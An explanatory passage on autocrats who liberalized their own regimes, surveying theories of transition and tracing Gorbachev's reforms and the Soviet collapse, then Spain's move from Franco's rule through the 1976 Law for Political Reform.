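# Autocrats and Ruling Parties That Liberalized Their Own Regimes

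## What it means for a regime to liberalize itself

A dictatorship liberalizes itself when its own rulers loosen its controls. The best-known cases fall in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet Communist Party in 1985, cut back censorship and challenged his own party's officials. Juan Carlos, the dictator Francisco Franco's chosen successor, turned Spain into a parliamentary democracy. F. W. de Klerk, the last president of South Africa under white rule, negotiated with the opposition his party had long suppressed. Chiang Ching-kuo began liberalizing Taiwan, and military governments did the same in Brazil, Chile and, a generation later, Myanmar. These rulers had different aims, and some got the opposite of what they wanted.

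Rulers quite often help end their own dictatorships. In *How Countries Democratize* (1991), Samuel Huntington counted thirty-five countries that had left dictatorship, or seemed to be leaving it, between 1974 and 1990. In twenty-seven of them, the government either led the change or worked it out with the opposition. This seems puzzling because, as the political scientist Daniel Treisman points out in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), rulers lose by sharing power, and they start out so much stronger than anyone else that they should be able to prevent it.

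### Loosening a regime and ending it

A regime liberalizes when it loosens censorship, repression or the limits on organizing, even if voters still cannot remove it. *Transitions to Democracy* (Quinio, 1987) lists the typical gains: privacy, freedom of movement and speech, and court review of detention. A regime democratizes when it moves to free elections that the rulers can lose. People who argued over what Gorbachev "really" wanted often confused liberalization with democratization. Most political scientists define democracy by a short checklist, which James Loxton of the University of Sydney gave Yascha Mounk in *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*: free and fair elections, votes for all adults, and broad civil liberties. A country that lacks any one of them counts as authoritarian.

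Liberalization and democratization can each happen without the other. Huntington's thirty-five countries include six that had liberalized significantly by 1990 but had not democratized. Mexico was one of them. Its presidents in the 1980s were liberalizers, but the ruling party stayed in power until 2000.

Elections can also come before liberties. *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation* (Mainwaring 1989) gives the example of El Salvador, which held competitive elections while its citizens lacked basic protections. Mainwaring would not call that a democracy, so strictly speaking El Salvador had only the electoral half of democratization. Greece is a clearer case. Its military junta tried an opening in 1973 and shut it down within months. The junta collapsed the next year after a confrontation with Turkey over Cyprus, and the country still went on to hold free elections, with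 no help from the hardliner then in charge.

Many rulers who loosen their regimes want only a controlled opening, a limited reform whose bounds the regime sets and whose purpose is to strengthen it. Huntington argued in 1991 that such openings cannot last, because liberalization makes some people want democracy and others want repression. In his words, "the halfway house does not stand." That now looks too strong. Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* reports that by 2016 there were many more stable competitive authoritarian regimes, which hold contested elections on terms that favor the incumbents. Huntington was writing about openings that were mostly a few years old, and he may have mistaken a common outcome for an inevitable one.

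The kind of dictatorship matters too. Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who had lived under Franco, saw that Franco's Spain was plainly no democracy and yet did not much resemble Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. He called those two totalitarian: among other things, they required everybody to take part in official politics, through youth organizations, rallies and elections with 99 per cent majorities. An authoritarian regime in his sense wanted people to keep quiet and stay at home. (Loxton and most of his colleagues now use "authoritarian" for every regime that is not a democracy, which blurs the point.)

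Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* rates the independence of civil society as medium to high under authoritarian regimes, low under totalitarian ones, and in between under "post-totalitarian" ones. This affects whom a would-be reformer can bargain with. A Brazilian general could bargain with a working congress, legal parties and an autonomous Catholic Church, while a Soviet leader had far fewer organized partners outside his own party.

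### What a ruler has to manage

Treisman, drawing partly on the political scientist Milan Svolik, divides staying in power into three tasks. The ruler must keep the population from overthrowing him, which he does by buying people off, frightening them or both, with the help of surveillance and censorship. He must hold together his ruling coalition, the officers, party officials and other insiders whose support he needs. And he must handle foreign powers, which can protect him, cut off his money or defeat him in war. East Germany's rulers had depended heavily on Soviet protection, which they lost in 1989.

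Opening up is risky because a step that helps with one task can ruin another. When General Roberto Viola began to relax military rule in Argentina, his fellow officers replaced him with the hard-line General Leopoldo Galtieri. In Greece, the opening of 1973 encouraged students to protest at the Athens Polytechnic. The regime put the protest down with bloodshed, and officers who had disliked the reform from the start then took control.

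Much of the vocabulary for these quarrels among insiders comes from Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, whose 1986 book on transitions from authoritarian rule shaped the field. Hardliners are insiders who want to keep the regime closed, and softliners are insiders who favour some opening. Softliners need not be secret democrats. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, O'Donnell and Schmitter say that the two groups may be indistinguishable in a regime's early years, equally ready to use repression. Softliners differ from hardliners once they come to think that the regime will need some kind of electoral approval before long, and that it must grant certain freedoms soon if anyone is to take that approval seriously.

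Huntington calls the hardliners "standpatters" and divides the reformers into liberalizers, who want a milder dictatorship, and democratizers, who want to replace it. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because democratizers reassure hardliners by acting as if they only mean to liberalize, while liberalizers seek public support by hinting at democracy. He adds that some reformers probably did not know themselves how far they would go.

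In the usual account, a split between hardliners and softliners precedes the opening. Mainwaring agrees that some split is necessary but denies that it has to be about reform. Insiders may disagree about economic nationalism, for example, while agreeing that the dictatorship should continue. Their quarrel gives protesters room to act, and a faction in favour of opening appears only afterwards, to limit the damage. He thinks something like this happened in Argentina between 1969 and 1973.

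The wider research on democratization also gives reason for caution. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on 'Transitology'* that he and O'Donnell had almost no literature to work from and "ransacked" their colleagues' case studies. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes reviewed the later research and found strong evidence that richer countries are more likely to be democracies and that regimes are more likely to fall in economic downturns, but very few of the field's other arguments seemed to hold generally. "Hardliner" and "softliner" are best taken as labels for the positions insiders took in a particular dispute, not as predictions of what they will do next.

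### Three routes out

Huntington sorts transitions by who took the lead. In a transformation, the people in power lead the change, as they did in Spain and Brazil. In a transplacement, the government and opposition bring it about together, and he puts South Africa under de Klerk in this category. In a replacement, the opposition gains strength until the government collapses or is overthrown. He counts sixteen transformations, eleven transplacements and six replacements, plus two foreign interventions, in Grenada and Panama. Others have proposed between two and eight types, but according to the *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), a codebook for data on transitions, a three-way division of this kind has proved the most durable.

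Which route is open depends on the relative strength of factions in the government and the opposition. Huntington argues that transformation, or reform from above, requires reformers to be stronger than hardliners, the government to be stronger than the opposition, and opposition moderates to be stronger than extremists. Reform from above therefore tends to come from regimes that are doing fairly well.

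Replacement was also more common among personal dictatorships. In his table it ended three of the seven personal dictatorships, two of the sixteen military regimes and one of the eleven one-party regimes. Soldiers can go back to their barracks and a ruling party can stand for election, but a personal dictator has no similar role to take up. The numbers are small, and he calls the categories rough approximations. He counts Chile as a personal dictatorship, for example, though he says it was partly a military regime.

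Transitions on the first two routes often involve a pact, a negotiated bargain between insiders and opposition that protects each side's main interests. Departing officers almost always asked for immunity from prosecution for what they had done in power and for continued autonomy for the armed forces. Their success depended on how strong they still were. Peru's military dictated its terms, while Uruguay's had to make some concessions. In Greece and Argentina, where the armed forces had just been humiliated, civilian politicians rejected the demands outright. Pacts can also limit the new democracy because, as Linz and Stepan note, they may keep undemocratic restrictions in place beyond the first free election.

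### Five explanations

Scholars have given at least five explanations for why a ruler with the upper hand would start down any of these routes, and the explanations are not always mutually exclusive.

Rulers may liberalize because they fear something worse. General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, who led Peru back to elections, spoke of what governing was doing to the army. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have built a formal theory on the fear of revolution. The fear is reasonable. Greek and Argentine officers went to prison after their regimes collapsed, and a firing squad shot Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu, while most leaders who arranged their own exit went home in peace.

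Rulers may liberalize because they expect to win free elections. Indira Gandhi in India and the generals in Turkey held elections believing that voters would keep them or their allies in office. Huntington notes that such expectations were usually wrong, but Dan Slater and Joseph Wong describe strong ruling parties whose expectations proved correct.

Rulers may liberalize by mistake, making concessions that they think will strengthen the regime but that undermine it. Treisman finds some kind of mistake behind more than two thirds of democratizations since 1800. He defines a mistake as a choice that, given the real odds at the time, was worse for the ruler than another feasible choice, so a gamble that was worth taking does not count even if it failed. Adam Przeworski had earlier used a game between factions to show how reformers can go further than they meant to.

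Insiders may also choose a covert reformer, a leader they expect to preserve the regime but who turns out to favour changing it, or comes to favour change in office. Treisman counts Juan Carlos and his prime minister Adolfo Suárez as covert reformers, so in his scheme Franco's circle brought about Spain's transition by mistake, while Franco's heirs chose it deliberately.

Finally, some reformers may have thought dictatorship wrong, or at least out of date for a country like theirs. Huntington finds this motive in Spain, Brazil, Hungary and Turkey. Dankwart Rustow, an earlier theorist of transitions, thought leaders' values mattered little compared with the concrete steps they were willing to take. Mainwaring replies that democracy has worked in Latin America only where it was political elites' first choice. But his claim is about keeping a democracy, and he saw "few true democrats" among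 the people who began the openings.

Several of these explanations can fit one event. A general may fear prison, overrate his popularity and believe in elections at the same time.

### What to ask of each case

Four questions help to pull the explanations apart: who decided, what they expected, what else they could have done, and what followed.

It is often hard to tell who made the decision to liberalize. Until the night of the 1988 plebiscite in Chile, it was not clear whether General Augusto Pinochet or the rest of the junta had the last word. It is even harder to tell what reformers expected to happen, because they had to hide so much. Speeches are poor evidence and memoirs are self-serving, though a memoir that admits an error deserves some weight, because few politicians like to admit errors.

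The third question, whether the ruler had a better option, is central to any argument about mistakes. If he had none, he did not blunder, however badly things ended for him. Treisman therefore requires an alternative that the ruler could have taken without much of the preceding history having been different. Turkey's General Kenan Evren named one when he regretted not having founded a pro-military party after the 1980 coup. This kind of reasoning always involves some guesswork.

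An opening can lead to democracy, to a crackdown or to neither. Huntington counted Nigeria and Sudan among his transformations, and both returned to authoritarian rule. In USAID's *Theories of Democratic Change II*, a Michigan State University team similarly concluded that most small shifts away from authoritarianism do not predict steady progress toward democracy. The outcome is also a poor guide to what rulers intended, since both rulers who meant to keep power and rulers who meant to give it up have lost elections.

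The Soviet Union, Spain, South Africa, Taiwan, Brazil, Chile and Myanmar all qualify as cases of self-liberalization because insiders took the decisive first steps while they still controlled the government and the army. Revolutions and foreign occupations do not qualify because insiders made no decision to open up. In Romania, Ceaușescu's entourage contained hardly any reformers, and in Panama, American troops removed the government.

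The comparison includes China because its leaders could have tried a similar opening and chose not to. Treisman concedes that his study, which covers only countries that democratized, can reveal little about why some rulers make mistakes and others do not. A comparison of only the seven openings would have the same flaw.

Opposition groups pushed for change in every one of these countries, however, and Huntington admits that the line between reform led from above and negotiated reform is fuzzy. South Africa is closest to that line, because an earlier, more limited reform had already ended in township revolt and troops on the streets before de Klerk took office.

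## The Soviet Union: Gorbachev's reforms, 1985–1991

In 1985 the Soviet Union had dissidents but no organized opposition. Paul Gregory, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, finds no widespread popular demand for change. Most citizens accepted the official ideology and were probably more optimistic about the future than their leaders. Six years later the Communist Party had lost power and the country had split into fifteen states, though Mikhail Gorbachev, who began the changes, had intended neither outcome.

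### What Gorbachev inherited

Three Soviet leaders died in 28 months: Leonid Brezhnev in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. Each had led the country as general secretary of the Communist Party.

The economy was slowing too. On Gregory's figures, growth had declined since 1970 to about 2 per cent a year in the five years before Gorbachev took office. Oil was the main source of the hard currency that paid for imports. According to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *The Father of Perestroika*, a barrel cost $35 in 1980 and less than $10 in 1986, and the steepest part of that fall came after Gorbachev took over. Soviet troops had also been fighting in Afghanistan since December 1979. The last of them left in February 1989, although the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, still wanted to delay the withdrawal and send another brigade.

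None of this forced anyone to attempt radical reform. Gregory thinks 2 per cent growth was hard for a superpower to accept but "far from fatal", and most Western analysts expected the Soviet Union to muddle along. Output kept growing until the country's last two years, by which time Gorbachev had taken much of the old system apart. Gregory suspects that China's success unsettled Soviet leaders more than any comparison with the West. China had begun its economic reforms in 1979 and was growing at almost 10 per cent a year.

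The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Party, chose Gorbachev, its youngest member at 54, because it had no plausible older candidates left. According to Prospect's *The accidental hero of 1989*, Andrei Gromyko, then foreign minister, assured his colleagues that Gorbachev was like them and had the vigour to restore the country's prestige. Gorbachev described a different conversation in Der Spiegel's *Mikhail Gorbachev* (2011), an interview. He said he met Gromyko half an hour before the decisive meeting and told him that the people were demanding change and that it would be risky. By his account, Gromyko agreed completely, and they were done in five minutes.

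Both stories may be true, since "change" could mean almost anything. Gregory notes that Gorbachev had a reputation as a reformer but had never put forward a reform programme. Franco's circle had likewise chosen an heir who surprised them.

### Why economic reform became political

Gorbachev's first steps were conventional. He called for "acceleration" of the economy and began a campaign against alcohol, which reduced tax revenue just as oil income was shrinking. He also began to speak of *glasnost*, or openness. He expected modest repairs to be enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Listening to Mikhail S. Gorbachev* quotes him telling students in 1989 that he had thought "all we needed to do was improve something here" and perfect something there. By then he had concluded that the country had to reform everything fundamentally.

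Gorbachev changed his mind partly because officials could so easily ignore him. In April 1985 he issued a decree on farming, and the economist Anders Åslund asked an official at the agriculture ministry what it really meant. "Not a thing!" replied the man, who saw no reason to care about a decree signed by the general secretary. Gregory, who retells the story, adds that the ministries had also ignored Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin when he tried in 1965 to give factories more freedom. Gorbachev had seen them thwart that reform and feared they would do the same to his.

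Political reform came to serve economic reform as a way to deal with obstructive officials. Gorbachev sacked many of them, but their replacements came up through the same system and answered only to the people above them. Newspapers could expose officials whose superiors protected them, and voters could remove them. Gorbachev told Der Spiegel that glasnost had to come first because the Party's district leader had been a king in his district and the regional leader a czar.

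Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's advisers, had worked out a much fuller plan by the end of 1985. He had spent a decade as ambassador to Canada, a kind of exile after he published an article that his superiors thought unpatriotic. Gorbachev put him in charge of propaganda. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, Yakovlev wrote several drafts of a memorandum on the plan that year but held it back because he thought himself too junior.

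In the version of *The Priority of Political Development* that he dated 25 December, Yakovlev (1985) proposed that every election offer at least two candidates. He wanted the parliament, which met to approve the plan and the budget, to become a working body that made binding decisions and held votes of confidence in the government. Judges would serve ten years instead of five, and interfering in their cases would become a crime. He also asked for laws to protect private letters and telephone calls, and for ways to exercise the rights of speech, assembly, religion and travel.

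Under Yakovlev's plan, the Party would still control nominations, which makes it a controlled opening, though a very generous one. In 2003 Yakovlev wrote that he had meant to use the totalitarian party's own discipline to break with totalitarianism, which would make him a covert reformer from the start. This is hard to check against the memorandum, because he supported his proposals with quotations from Lenin, as either a sincere Leninist or a man hiding his intentions would have done.

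### From Chernobyl to the Party conference

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Officials hid how bad the accident was, and Gorbachev said nothing about it in public for more than two weeks. Afterwards he gave editors much more freedom, partly because he had seen the harm secrecy could do.

In January 1987 Gorbachev asked a plenum, or full meeting, of the Central Committee to accept elections with more than one candidate. The committee's few hundred senior officials formally chose the Party's leadership. He expected competition to revive the Party, but he was asking the officials to risk their own jobs, and their support was lukewarm.

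A second plenum, in June, dealt with the economy. A new law freed factory managers from most of the ministries' orders, and Gorbachev expected them to produce more. His economists had promised easy gains from decentralization. But the factories still had no real owners and no market prices to show what was scarce. Planners had run a small test in 1976 by easing production targets. Output growth slowed, and factories used their resources no more efficiently.

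Officials had obstructed Kosygin's reform, but they let this one proceed because, according to Gregory, they could make money from it. Managers could set up cooperatives, lease state equipment to their own businesses and even found banks, while bureaucrats could sell the licences. By 1990 a well-placed Soviet trader could buy three tons of oil for a dollar and sell it abroad for $300. Nobody had secure title to property, so it made sense to strip assets quickly and invest nothing.

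Resistance inside the Party came into the open in March 1988, when the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a long letter from Nina Andreyeva, a chemistry teacher in Leningrad, who defended Stalin's record and attacked the reformers. For about three weeks many officials and editors took it for the new official line, until *Pravda*, the Party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal. Reformers suspected that Yegor Ligachev, the Politburo's leading conservative, was behind the letter. Yakovlev came to believe that the KGB, the security police, was paying Andreyeva, though the only source for this is his own suspicion.

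Gorbachev responded by bypassing the officials. At the Nineteenth Party Conference in the summer of 1988, he won approval for a new parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies, whose members would face contested elections. In September he closed the Central Committee's industrial departments, through which the Party had supervised the economy. Reformers around him expected quick progress in 1989.

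Gorbachev had underestimated how much Party officials did. The Soviet Union was formally a federation of republics, each with its own government and even a right to secede, but the republics obeyed Moscow because Party officials ran them and took orders from the central Party leadership. These officials also found steel for factories that ran short, a problem that market economies handle through prices. Gorbachev weakened the Party hierarchy before a market or a federal government could take over its work. Shops emptied, and people again needed ration coupons for sugar.

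### Elections and the end of the Party's monopoly

The elections of 26 March 1989 were only partly free. The rules reserved a third of the seats for official organizations, including 100 that the Party filled from its own list. Gorbachev's foreign-policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, was on that list and felt uneasy about it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1989* (2009). In ordinary districts a candidate needed more than half the votes, and voters could cross out a name even when it was the only one on the ballot. Yuri Solovyov, the Party's chief in Leningrad, ran unopposed and lost. Boris Yeltsin, whom Gorbachev had removed as the Party's chief in Moscow, won the city by a landslide.

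Gorbachev had hoped voters would remove obstructive officials and strengthen the reformers within the Party. Many were voted out, but the defeated officials kept their places in the Party and blamed him. On 2 May, Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev felt he was losing the levers of power for good, that this feeling kept him from going further, and that he had "no concept of where we are going". Chernyaev expected the state to collapse into something like chaos.

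Chernyaev's diary is the best source on these years because he witnessed much of what he describes and admired Gorbachev without flattering him. The 1990 volume of *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev* (Chernyaev, 2010) opens with the Party already losing its hold on the country. Communists had fallen from power across Eastern Europe because Gorbachev would not send troops to save them. The Baltic republics wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and until late 1989 Gorbachev had believed that talks and economic pressure would keep them in.

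At the end of January 1990, Yakovlev told Chernyaev in strict secrecy that he had described the Politburo to Gorbachev as the biggest obstacle to reform. He had urged Gorbachev to go on television within days and promise land to the peasants, independence for the republics in a looser union, and a multi-party system. Within a couple of weeks, Gorbachev should then have the Congress elect him president. Chernyaev remarked that they were talking about a coup d'état, and Yakovlev agreed. Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev was hesitating.

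Gorbachev slowly took part of the advice. When the Politburo discussed the presidency in February, Ligachev demanded that the Central Committee nominate the president, and Gorbachev gave way. The head of the Moscow Party then warned that the Supreme Soviet, the country's standing parliament, would see this as a continuation of the Party's old monopoly on power and reject the plan. In March the Congress removed the Party's guaranteed "leading role" from Article 6 of the constitution and elected Gorbachev president.

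Gorbachev expected the presidency to free him from the Politburo, and it largely did. But he had relied on Party officials to carry out his orders, and the presidency had no comparable organization. He had also preferred to be elected by the Congress, which he thought was the fairest method, rather than in a national election, which would have taken longer. In June 1991 Yeltsin won the presidency of Russia, the largest republic, by popular vote, and could claim a mandate that Gorbachev never had.

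Gorbachev also refused to negotiate with the new opposition. After a huge demonstration in Moscow in February 1990, Vadim Bakatin, the interior minister, told the Politburo that the police had won no victory by frightening people away, and he proposed round-table talks like those Poland's Communists had held a year earlier. Gorbachev called the movement's leaders "political scoundrels" who represented nobody and rejected the idea, so the Soviet Union had no pact between the regime and the opposition.

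### Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius

A ruler who is losing control can fall back on the army. Helsinki Watch, a human rights organization, counted at least six occasions between Gorbachev's rise to power and January 1991 when Soviet forces attacked largely unarmed civilians, killing nearly 200 people in all.

In Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, soldiers broke up a demonstration for independence on 9 April 1989 and killed about twenty people. *Masterpieces of History* (Savranskaya, Blanton and Zubok, 2010) prints the record of the Politburo's discussion eleven days later. Gorbachev complained that his officials saw political methods as weakness, and that Georgia's leaders had "sat in a bunker and relied only on force". But he also said that when he landed in Moscow from a trip abroad, he had heard that troops were in Tbilisi, had understood that something was about to happen, and had not questioned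 the decision. This is far from ordering an attack, but it shows that he had some warning. Ligachev maintained that Gorbachev had known about the order to use force. At the end of the discussion, Gorbachev told the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that the army must not act in this way again without a Politburo decision.

In January 1990, mobs in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, were murdering Armenians, and the nationalist Popular Front had taken over much of the republic. Moscow declared a state of emergency and sent in the army. Soldiers came under fire and shot back. Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev wrote of hundreds of casualties. He thought Gorbachev had a duty to stop the massacres but had no political solution beyond that. Within a day, the crowds' main slogan called for leaving the Soviet Union. In southern Russia, people protested against the call-up of reservists, saying they wanted no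 "new Afghanistan".

The gravest case was in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence in March 1990. In January 1991, Soviet troops seized buildings there and killed 14 people. *Moscow News* called it the first such attack on freely elected authorities, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Gorbachev said that he had known nothing beforehand, and in 2011 he told Der Spiegel that both Tbilisi and Vilnius had happened "behind my back". He blamed people in the KGB leadership who wanted to wreck a political settlement. *Darkness in Lithuania*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, found it hard to believe that a commander-in-chief had not known.

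Four days after the shooting, Chernyaev had a resignation letter ready in his secretary's safe. "But why tanks?" he asked Gorbachev, telling him that they would ruin his cause. Gorbachev replied that Chernyaev did not understand. He said that this was the army, and that he could not openly condemn it after the Lithuanians had humiliated officers and their families in the garrisons. He admitted that he was protecting the people who had carried out the attack because he could not risk losing them, but not that he had ordered it. Chernyaev concluded that Gorbachev had joined the hardliners against his will, after losing every other base of support. He left the letter in the safe because the Gulf War had just begun.

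Gorbachev disliked force, sometimes tolerated it, and would not use it on the scale that might have held the country together. The evidence does not support claims that he never used it or that he secretly directed it. The force he did allow helped pull the country apart. *Masterpieces of History* argues that the crackdown in Tbilisi eroded the fear on which the state's power had rested.

### The coup and the end

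By spring 1991, hardliners wanted a state of emergency and the return of censorship, while radicals were leaving Gorbachev for Yeltsin. At a Central Committee meeting in April, he lost patience with his critics and announced that he was resigning as general secretary. The Politburo met for three hours without him and asked him to stay. Meanwhile, about a hundred of his supporters had signed up for a new party. He withdrew his resignation because he had joined the Party at 19 and his grandfather had been a Communist too.

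Gorbachev put his hopes in a new treaty that would give the republics more power and leave defence and foreign affairs to the centre. In a referendum in March 1991, 76 per cent of voters had backed preserving a reformed union. The signing was set for 20 August. President Bush had passed on a warning about a coup, but Gorbachev went on holiday to the Crimea because he thought only idiots would risk a coup that would bring them down too.

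On 18 August a delegation arrived at Gorbachev's villa and his telephones went dead. The plotters, around a dozen ministers and senior Party officials, included Yazov and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, whom Gorbachev had appointed. They wanted him to plead ill health and give up the presidency, and he refused. In Moscow Yeltsin led the resistance, and special forces refused to storm his headquarters. The coup collapsed within three days.

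The plotters had meant to save the union, but their coup led to its collapse. Yeltsin suspended the Party's activities in Russia, and in December he agreed with the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus to dissolve the Soviet Union. When Der Spiegel's interviewers told Gorbachev that an aide had advised him to send special forces by helicopter to arrest all three leaders, he answered that doing so might have led to civil war. He resigned on 25 December.

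### What Gorbachev thought he got wrong

On the twentieth anniversary of the coup, Jonathan Steele (2011) of the *Guardian* asked Gorbachev what he regretted. Gorbachev first said that he had spent too long trying to reform the Party and should have left it in April 1991 to found a new one. He also regretted starting to reform the union too late, not sending Yeltsin away as an ambassador, and going on holiday. He thought that spending 10 or 15 billion roubles of the 100-billion-rouble weapons budget on filling the shops would have won support for the government.

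Gorbachev's regret about the Party deserves the most weight. It was new, since he had only wondered about it in his 1995 memoirs, and it went against a lifelong loyalty. It also matches what his advisers urged at the time, when it might have made a difference. His regret about the holiday is less convincing, because the men who cut off his telephones in the Crimea could probably have arrested him in Moscow.

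Gorbachev did not count perestroika, his programme of "restructuring", among his mistakes, and told Der Spiegel that he would launch it in exactly the same way again. He also denied that he should have copied China and put economic reform first. He told Steele that nothing would have happened in the Soviet Union unless the people were involved. China's leaders later drew the opposite lesson from his fall.

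### The dispute over his aims

Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about Gorbachev himself. The political scientist Archie Brown sees him as a Communist reformer who became a social democrat of the Western European kind while in office. Much of Chernyaev's diary fits this view. Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev believed in no ideology. Early in 1990 he also saw a note on preparing to hand back the Party's special telephones, security details and buildings, which made sense only if the Party was to become one among several. But the diary also records Gorbachev refusing to meet with the opposition. Chernyaev watched the crowds that February and thought of Tsar Nicholas II, who had granted freedom in 1905 but wanted people to use it only as he saw fit.

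Vladislav Zubok's view is much harsher. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his book *Collapse*, the breakup was not inevitable, and Gorbachev's misguided reforms starved the government of resources and strengthened the separatists. Gregory's figures help Zubok's case, since the economy began to shrink only after the reforms. The Irish Times reviewed the book favourably but called it "partisan history".

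Zubok's argument depends on a better course having been open to Gorbachev, which the historian Chris Miller disputes. Miller argues that powerful lobbies in farming, energy and the arms industry blocked the economic changes Gorbachev wanted, so he could not simply have followed China. Kosygin's failure and the agriculture official's contempt suggest that Miller is partly right. But Gregory reports that the central planning agencies carried out Gorbachev's reform decrees without objecting, although they disliked them, and that many opponents accepted forced retirement with little protest. The lobbies may have been able to defend their budgets but not to stop Gorbachev from dismantling the system around them.

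The biographer William Taubman attributes Gorbachev's conduct to his self-confidence, optimism and aversion to bloodshed. These traits explain well why he let Eastern Europe go and why he went on holiday in August 1991, but not as well why, by Chernyaev's account, he so often acted a year late.

Whether Gorbachev made a mistake in Treisman's sense depends on which of these readings is right. A ruler who wanted above all to keep his office and hold his country together could have done much less in 1987 and 1988, and would almost certainly have been safer. But it is not clear that Gorbachev was such a ruler by the end. Chernyaev recorded that in November 1989 Gorbachev told three of his aides, one after another, that he had fulfilled his mission. Chernyaev agreed, but doubted that Gorbachev would want to leave.

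## Spain: the dictatorship's parliament votes for its own end, 1975–1977

The men who ended Francisco Franco's dictatorship, unlike Gorbachev, kept its laws, army and ministries running and used them to call free elections. On 18 November 1976, almost a year after Franco's death, his parliament, the Cortes, voted 425 to 59, with 13 abstentions, for a law that let an elected parliament replace it. Members then gave themselves a long ovation, as Blakeley (2016) recounts in *«Vestir el muñeco»*, a study of how the law's managers got it passed.

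### Franco's heir and his guardian

A 1947 law declared Spain a kingdom and let Franco choose the king. In 1969 he picked Juan Carlos, a grandson of the last king, over the prince's father, who had the better claim. Juan Carlos swore loyalty to the principles of the National Movement, the only legal party. Franco counted on Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, his closest collaborator, to hold the new king to that oath, and made him prime minister in June 1973. That December ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, killed Carrero with a bomb in Madrid, and Franco replaced him with Carlos Arias Navarro. Nobody can know what Carrero would have done after Franco's death, but the king would have found him much harder to remove than Arias.

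Franco died on 20 November 1975. In his testament he asked Spaniards to give Juan Carlos the loyalty they had given him. The king kept Arias in office. When the new government was sworn in, the king spoke to it about the economy and did not mention democracy.

### Arias's reform

In the first months of 1976, strikes spread through Madrid, the industrial towns around Barcelona and the Basque city of Vitoria, where police killed five people. But by mid-March the government believed it could keep control of the streets, according to the political scientist Sánchez-Cuenca's *El cambio político en la transición española* (2012). He and a colleague compiled monthly strike figures and records of almost 2,000 demonstrations.

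Arias's deputy, Manuel Fraga, admired Britain's gradual approach to change. He wanted a lower house elected by universal suffrage and an upper house in which regions, official unions and cultural bodies would choose the members. He submitted his reforms as several separate bills. The Cortes passed one on public meetings almost unanimously. On the morning of 9 June it legalized political associations, but that afternoon its president, fearing the government would lose, postponed a vote on changing the penal code, which still made it a crime to join one. The constitutional bill had meanwhile stalled in the National Council, the Movement's upper body.

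Adolfo Suárez, the minister in charge of the Movement, was one of the people obstructing Fraga. *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976* (Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez, 2023) quotes a paper in which he warned that changing the philosophy of Franco's laws might amount to a break with the regime. In June he asked Fraga whether a clause in a campaign plan would let the Communists take part indirectly, and said the government could not go that far. Suárez legalized the Communists ten months later.

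In April *Newsweek* reported that the king considered Arias "an unmitigated disaster", and the palace did not deny it. On 1 July the king asked for Arias's resignation. Sánchez-Cuenca doubts the view, found in most histories, that Arias's reform was doomed. He argues that the National Council could only give advice, and that a more stubborn government might have reached a settlement with the Cortes that left the opposition on the margins. If he is right, Juan Carlos could have had a controlled opening but chose a riskier course.

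### How the king got his candidate

The king had to choose a prime minister from three names given to him by the Council of the Realm, which hardliners controlled. But its chairman was Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, the king's former tutor, who also presided over the Cortes. He devised a way of proposing and eliminating names that left Suárez third on the list, with 12 of 16 votes, behind two better-known ministers with 15 and 13. Fernández-Miranda told the press that he could now offer the king what he had asked for.

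In his memoir *Reconciliación* (2025), Juan Carlos says he had been dropping hints to Suárez for months. He once whispered, "The bread is in the oven," and Suárez later asked whether it was done yet. In the passages Infobae printed in *Juan Carlos I, sobre su elección de Suárez como presidente* (2026), the king also explains his choice. He describes Suárez as "a pure product of Francoism" who knew the regime from the inside, wanted change, and was too young to have experienced the civil war as an adult. Suárez stood for the "reform without rupture" that the king wanted.

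The opposition was dismayed, and the regime's senior figures thought Suárez a lightweight. But his obscurity proved useful. Because nobody else would have picked him, everyone understood that he was the king's personal choice, and from then on a vote against him looked like a vote against the king.

### From law to law

Over the summer Suárez collected at least four drafts of a reform. He then asked Fernández-Miranda for another, which arrived on 23 August. Fernández-Miranda's principle was to go "from law to law", so that the old rules would stay in force until new ones replaced them. Franco's regime had seven Fundamental Laws instead of a constitution, and Article 10 of the succession law allowed the Cortes to amend or repeal them if voters approved in a referendum. The new law would be the eighth, so members who had sworn to uphold the first seven could vote for it without feeling that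 they had broken their oath. Blakeley thinks this appearance of legal continuity mattered a good deal.

*Ley 1/1977, de 4 de enero, para la Reforma Política* (BOE, 1977) has only five articles and a few transitional provisions. It bases democracy on the sovereign will of the people and declares fundamental rights inviolable. All adult Spaniards would elect a Congress of 350 deputies and a Senate of 207 members, and the king could appoint additional senators, up to a fifth of the elected number. The king could also put any political question of national interest to a referendum, and if the Cortes did not act on the result, it would be dissolved.

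The most important provision of the Law for Political Reform was Article 3, which set out how the next parliament could change the constitution. An absolute majority in each house would be enough, or an absolute majority of the two sitting together if the Senate refused to agree. Either way, a referendum had to follow. Franco's rules had required two thirds of the Cortes, and the constitution of 1978 again requires two thirds for its most protected parts. For about two years, Spain's basic laws were easier to rewrite than they had been before or have been since. The law itself legalized no party and repealed nothing by name. Its title also helped its defenders, who could say that a law *for* political reform prejudged nothing and merely let Spaniards decide.

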